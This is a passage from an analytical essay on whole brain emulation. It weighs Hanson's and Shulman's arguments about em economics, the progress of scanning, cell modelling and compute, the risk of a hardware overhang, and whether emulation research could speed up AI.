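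Such a group would also be more productive, because it could save an em when rested and alert and start every short task from that state. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold. Wages would already be down to the cost of hardware, so even a modest advantage would let the group outbid ems who wanted to go on living. A superorganism might also be readier for war, because it could replace its losses from saved copies. It could accept a first strike that destroyed the enemy but led to retaliation killing 90% of its own members, which people who valued their own lives would see as a disaster.

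Resetting a worker, however, erases what it has learned. Hanson pointed out in the comments on Caplan's review that in many jobs people learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. Shulman's answer is to save a new state after the em has learned something, but its values could also shift before each new save. The method therefore suits guards and inspectors better than managers. Hanson used a milder version of the idea in the book, where short-lived copies do most of the work and ems trust their copy-relatives more than people trust their families.

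### Did Hanson contradict himself?

These arguments help test Hanson's reply to the commenter on Overcoming Bias who had accused him of inconsistency. He wrote that locality is "only one of several things that can go wrong", and that a world full of one person's copies need not have a single ruler.

That distinction is real, and the wage mechanism supports it. Copies of one lawyer could take most legal jobs while working for rival firms in different countries. But Hanson also feared in 2009 that the first team might gain great power, which the distinction does not cover. The better defence is that the two arguments assume different conditions. In 2008 he imagined that the first ems would be very expensive and that many small improvements would make them cheaper, much as if computing came last. In 2009 he was worried about what would happen if computing did not come last. The two positions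 are compatible only if his doubts about a takeover apply mainly to expensive ems, but in 2008 he had stated those doubts more generally. Another commenter noticed this gap, and took the possibility of a sudden insight as strong evidence that a small group in a basement could get far ahead.

The first commenter objected that things go wrong almost automatically if nobody gains control, because unchecked competition erodes human values. Shulman argues in his paper that superorganisms make it easier for one power to rule the world, perhaps with terrible values, but that two states that distrust each other could also use joint teams of their copies to enforce a treaty and restrain competition. In his 2009 ranking, Hanson counts a large number of competitors only as an advantage and leaves out the danger that competition will erode human values.

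## Which technology is on course to come last, and should any be hurried or slowed?

Hanson's ranking can guide funding only if people can tell which technology will be ready last. As of 2026, computing power is the closest to ready and cell modelling seems the furthest away. That order could change, because nobody knows how much biological detail an em needs.

### Scanning has reached the fruit fly

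To scan a brain closely enough for emulation, researchers preserve it after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes in a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

The largest finished connectome covers the 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly (Live Science, *New map of a male fly central nervous system*). The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced it in September, but Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) had already included it in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* a year earlier. The largest samples from mammals are about a cubic millimetre, which is 0.2% of a mouse's brain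 and about a millionth of a human's. People have fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample.

The first roundworm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. For mice, the cost is still above $1,000 per neuron, according to Schons in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost more than $86 trillion.

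But estimates of the cost and time are falling quickly. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7–21 billion and that the project might take 17 years. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, now sees a way to do the whole job in about five years for $100 million. His plan relies on swelling the tissue so that light microscopes can show its synapses, giving each neuron its own colour with protein "barcodes", and using Google's PATHFINDER software for much of the proofreading.

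Nobody has yet made this combination work on a whole mammalian brain. Barcodes must reach nearly every neuron, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that one virus that could carry them through the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of the brain's cells. Even if the plan succeeds, $100 million for a mouse brain is about $1.40 per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost about $120 billion.

Still, the estimate for scanning a mouse brain fell at least seventyfold within a few years, which supports Hanson's doubts that scanning would progress predictably. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so a single large grant could also change the pace.

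### Cell models are short of data

Cell modelling is at present limited mainly by a lack of measurements, whereas Hanson expected it to depend on insight. A connectome leaves out much of how each neuron responds, so researchers record living neurons and adjust the model's equations until the model behaves as the neurons do.

By Schons's count, the best recordings cover about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, 50% in a roundworm, 2% in a mouse, 1% in a fruit fly and almost none in a human. Most are too slow to catch every signal. He thinks recording a mouse's whole brain may have to wait until late this century, if it ever happens. Researchers can take years to photograph dead tissue, but they must record a living brain while it is working.

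Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way around this. Researchers would learn from small animals how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour, then use this to fill in the missing values for larger brains. Synapse size predicts synapse strength in mouse cortex, which is some evidence that this can work. But most connectomes contain little molecular information. Even for the roundworm, highly predictive models that learn from recordings alone might need almost ten times as much data as exists.

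The best whole-brain model is of the fruit fly. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, fed simulated sugar signals into the model's taste neurons, and the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. Schons points out that most of the simulated brain was silent during the test. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its synapses. An em with the same limitation would keep its old skills but could not learn a new customer's name.

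The shortage of data makes progress in cell modelling easier to predict than Hanson feared. Outsiders can track how many neurons researchers record and how well models do on tests such as ZAPBench, where models predict 30 seconds of a zebrafish's brain activity from the previous 10 seconds. A surprise is still possible because researchers don't know which biological details matter. If very few do, little work may remain.

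### Computing power is nearly ready for a simple em

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, whereas IBM had expected real-time speed by 2019. The model was also simpler than a brain, with about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The team guessed its wiring from a magnetic resonance scan far too coarse to show single cells.

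In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They too inferred the wiring from brain scans of living people, and used point neurons and synapses that never change. Their program performed 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of the peak speed of the processors it used. Moving data between processors and memory took much of the time.

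The team also tested a method that creates random synapses each time the program needs them instead of storing them, which cut memory use to about a fifth. The method would not work for an em, which needs the particular synapses in the scan and has to change them as it learns.

The computing power an em needs is very uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave estimates from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10^18, over a thousand times the low estimate, but the high estimate would require a computer more than 500 billion times faster. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, reaching the high estimate would take about 78 years.

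Zanichelli and colleagues also examine an intermediate case, in which each neuron has five electrically separate parts and its synapses change briefly with use. They estimate that emulating a human brain at this level of detail would require a cluster roughly as capable as Colossus, the 100,000-processor cluster that the company xAI built for AI. That estimate leaves out the lasting changes in synapses that store new memories.

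A computer can be powerful enough to run an em without creating an overhang. Large supercomputers typically cost about $600 million. Suppose, generously, that one could already run an em at human speed. If prices halved every two years, the cost would take about 18 years to fall to $1 million, the sum in Sandberg's measure of overshoot. An em that arrived in the 2030s would therefore be expensive, whichever technology came last.

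The overhang also depends on which part of the computer limits the em. Every two years over the past two decades, processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed of connections between chips has grown by a factor of 1.4. If the number of ems per million dollars started at one, a twenty-year wait would raise it to about 59,000 at the first rate but only 29 at the second.

### How the level of detail changes the order

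If simple neuron models are good enough, large projects already have nearly enough computing power but still lack the scans and cell models. Cell modelling then looks more likely than scanning to finish last, because new microscopes and software can speed up scanning but do little to help researchers record a living human brain for those models.

If an em has to simulate hundreds of parts per neuron or detailed chemistry, computing could come last, as Hanson would like. But that order isn't guaranteed, because the same requirement would also delay scanning and cell modeling. Scans would have to identify more molecules, and researchers would have to measure how those molecules affect each type of cell.

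The three dates also affect each other. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes large models made of individual neurons as needing too much computation to run repeatedly while fitting them to a particular person. Cheaper computers would therefore help researchers build the models as well as run them. Hanson's complaint about DARPA assumed that funding hardware would not much change the date of cell modelling.

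### Would faster scanning be good or bad?

The worked example shows the effect of changing one date. As before, the hardware date is the year when a million dollars first buys enough hardware to run an em.

| | Hardware | Cell models | Scanning | First em | Last technology | Ems per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 35 | 40 | 40 | Scanning | 1,000 |
| Faster scanning | 20 | 35 | 30 | 35 | Cell modelling | 180 |
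| Faster cell modelling | 20 | 25 | 40 | 40 | Scanning | 1,000 |
| Both faster | 20 | 25 | 30 | 30 | Scanning | 32 |
| Faster hardware | 10 | 35 | 40 | 40 | Scanning | 33,000 |
| Late hardware | 38 | 35 | 40 | 40 | Scanning | 2 |
| Late hardware, faster scanning | 38 | 35 | 30 | 38 | Computing power | 1 |

Moving scanning from year 40 to year 30 cuts the overshoot from about 1,000 to about 180, but it also leaves cell modelling last, the order Hanson liked least. The entire reduction comes from moving scanning to year 35. Moving it earlier than that doesn't bring the first em forward, because the em still depends on cell models. It only removes the period in which people could watch working emulations of smaller brains while they waited for a human scan.

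If hardware is late, the same change makes computing the last technology to arrive and removes the overhang. This assumes that nobody will pay more than a million dollars for the first em. A project with $2.8 million could run one in year 35, as soon as the cell models were ready, but there would still be no overhang.

In this model, faster scanning can't increase the overhang. It can do harm only if scanning would otherwise have come last, and then only by reducing the warning people get. The evidence suggests that cell modelling is already on course to come last, which is the order Hanson liked least. If so, faster scanning would do little harm by his ranking, and it might help, because good connectomes would give neuroscientists better data for building cell models. If scans in year 30 brought the cell models forward from year 35 to year 31, a million dollars would run about 45 ems on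 arrival instead of 180.

Faster cell modelling leaves the overhang unchanged when scanning comes last, but it gives people fifteen years instead of five to see emulations of smaller brains. Faster hardware is the only change in the table that increases the overhang.

### The argument over OpenWorm

In May 2014 a LessWrong post, *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, applied Hanson's ranking to a decision about a donation. Differential technological development means speeding up some technologies relative to others to reduce risk. OpenWorm, a project to simulate the roundworm, had eleven hours left in its Kickstarter campaign. The post's author reasoned that Hanson's argument favoured advancing cell modelling, ideally in place of faster computers. He had pledged $250 and wondered whether to give much more based on one blog post.

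OpenWorm's coordinator replied that cell modelling had received too little attention, and that a whole animal with so few cells was a good place to start. He added that better cell models could help medicine even if nobody ever emulated a human. OpenWorm published its work openly, and he thought private funders might otherwise keep such technology to themselves. Open publication would also ease Hanson's worry about inequality among teams, because a team that was behind could use the same models.

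By then John had doubts. He had linked to an earlier discussion of neuromorphic AI, which uses mechanisms from the brain without copying any particular person. If cell models helped developers build such an AI first, it might be very capable but lack human values. John suspected it would also be harder to make provably safe than AI built on more mathematical methods.

Another commenter replied with essentially the overhang argument. The sooner people could simulate cells, the weaker the computers running the simulations would be, so the change would be gradual. John agreed only in part, because a technology that grows slowly can still become too powerful to control. Gradual change gives people time to notice a problem, but they also need to know how to fix it.

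A dozen years later, OpenWorm offers little support for either side's larger hopes or fears. Schons calls it and its successor BAAIWorm remarkable given their small budgets, but says the simulated worms have a limited range of behaviour and are often inaccurate. Developers have since built highly capable AI with an architecture very different from the brain's. This weakens the objection to OpenWorm in particular, though research on how the brain learns could still give AI developers useful ideas.

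### Could emulation research make AI more dangerous?

Critics of emulation research have generalized the neuromorphic objection. They argue that researchers would learn to reproduce useful parts of the brain long before they could copy a whole person, and that AI companies could use each part immediately. The hoped-for benefit, a digital mind with human values, would come only at the end. They conclude that emulation research is harmful by default, because a project that comes close to a full emulation without achieving it may only speed up AI.

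They also object to using machine learning to fill gaps in knowledge about cells. A trained substitute might make the model more capable without making it more like the person, and the "emulation" might gradually become an ordinary AI with some human parts.

Some people who share the worry about AI still favour mapping brains. They argue that a connectome of the cortex mainly shows what an animal has learned and reveals little about how it learns, which is what AI developers could use. Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem might help explain the drives behind human social behaviour, and engineers could perhaps build similar drives into AI.

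Both positions hold that the main danger is knowledge of how the brain learns, which is part of cell modelling, the technology Hanson wanted to speed up. Someone worried mainly about AI might therefore fund scanning and leave cell modelling alone, while someone worried mainly about a sudden arrival of ems might do the opposite. Neither can measure the effect on AI in advance. The case for mapping depends on scientists being able to study the social drives without learning much about the cortex.

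The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), which Hanson and Sandberg attended, considered whether speeding up emulation could make AI safer. According to its report, this would work only if advanced AI did not arrive too soon, a concerted effort could bring emulation forward significantly, and that effort did not create other risks. One speaker, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, thought it might be possible to upload a human brain within five years, and to scan every synapse in one year for less than $100 million. By comparison, Schons's more recent plan would spend $100 million on a mouse.

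### If AI comes first

Schons expects a human emulation within the next few decades, but not in the next few years. Most AI forecasts are for earlier dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The AI researcher Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a November 2026 debate. If either is right, AI will probably be doing most human work before anyone can emulate a human brain, and the workshop's first condition fails.

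Advanced AI might then complete the missing technologies quickly. It could take over proofreading, design experiments on cells and improve the models, but laboratories would still have to preserve, stain and photograph a whole brain. They would probably test the process on mice first, because a failed scan would destroy the only copy of the person. By one recent estimate, this work would take at least about a year even with superhuman AI. Scanning could then come last, although cell modelling might still be last if researchers had to watch neurons change over months.

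This looks bad by Hanson's ranking. Companies would already have built enormous computing capacity for AI, so the overhang could be large. If AI research had sped up the arrival of ems, the date would also be hard to predict from past trends. But anyone who wanted to run an em would have to outbid people using the same machines for AI. Schons estimates that even a simple human simulation needs about 20,000 graphics processors, and an em with human skills would struggle to earn enough to rent that many if AI could do the same work with fewer.

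Ems would therefore be unlikely to cause the sudden fall in wages that Hanson described, because AI would already have caused it or governments would have found a way to prevent it. His concern about copies would also matter less for jobs. But people might still want copies of themselves for other reasons, and the owners of the first scanner would still decide whom to scan.

The choice Hanson criticised would also matter much less today. In 2009, DARPA's $40 million might have had some influence on when computers became powerful enough for an em. Companies now build clusters like Colossus for AI, and they will go on doing so whatever happens in neuroscience. People who fund emulation can still affect when scanning and cell modelling are ready, but they have little control over when there is enough computing power.
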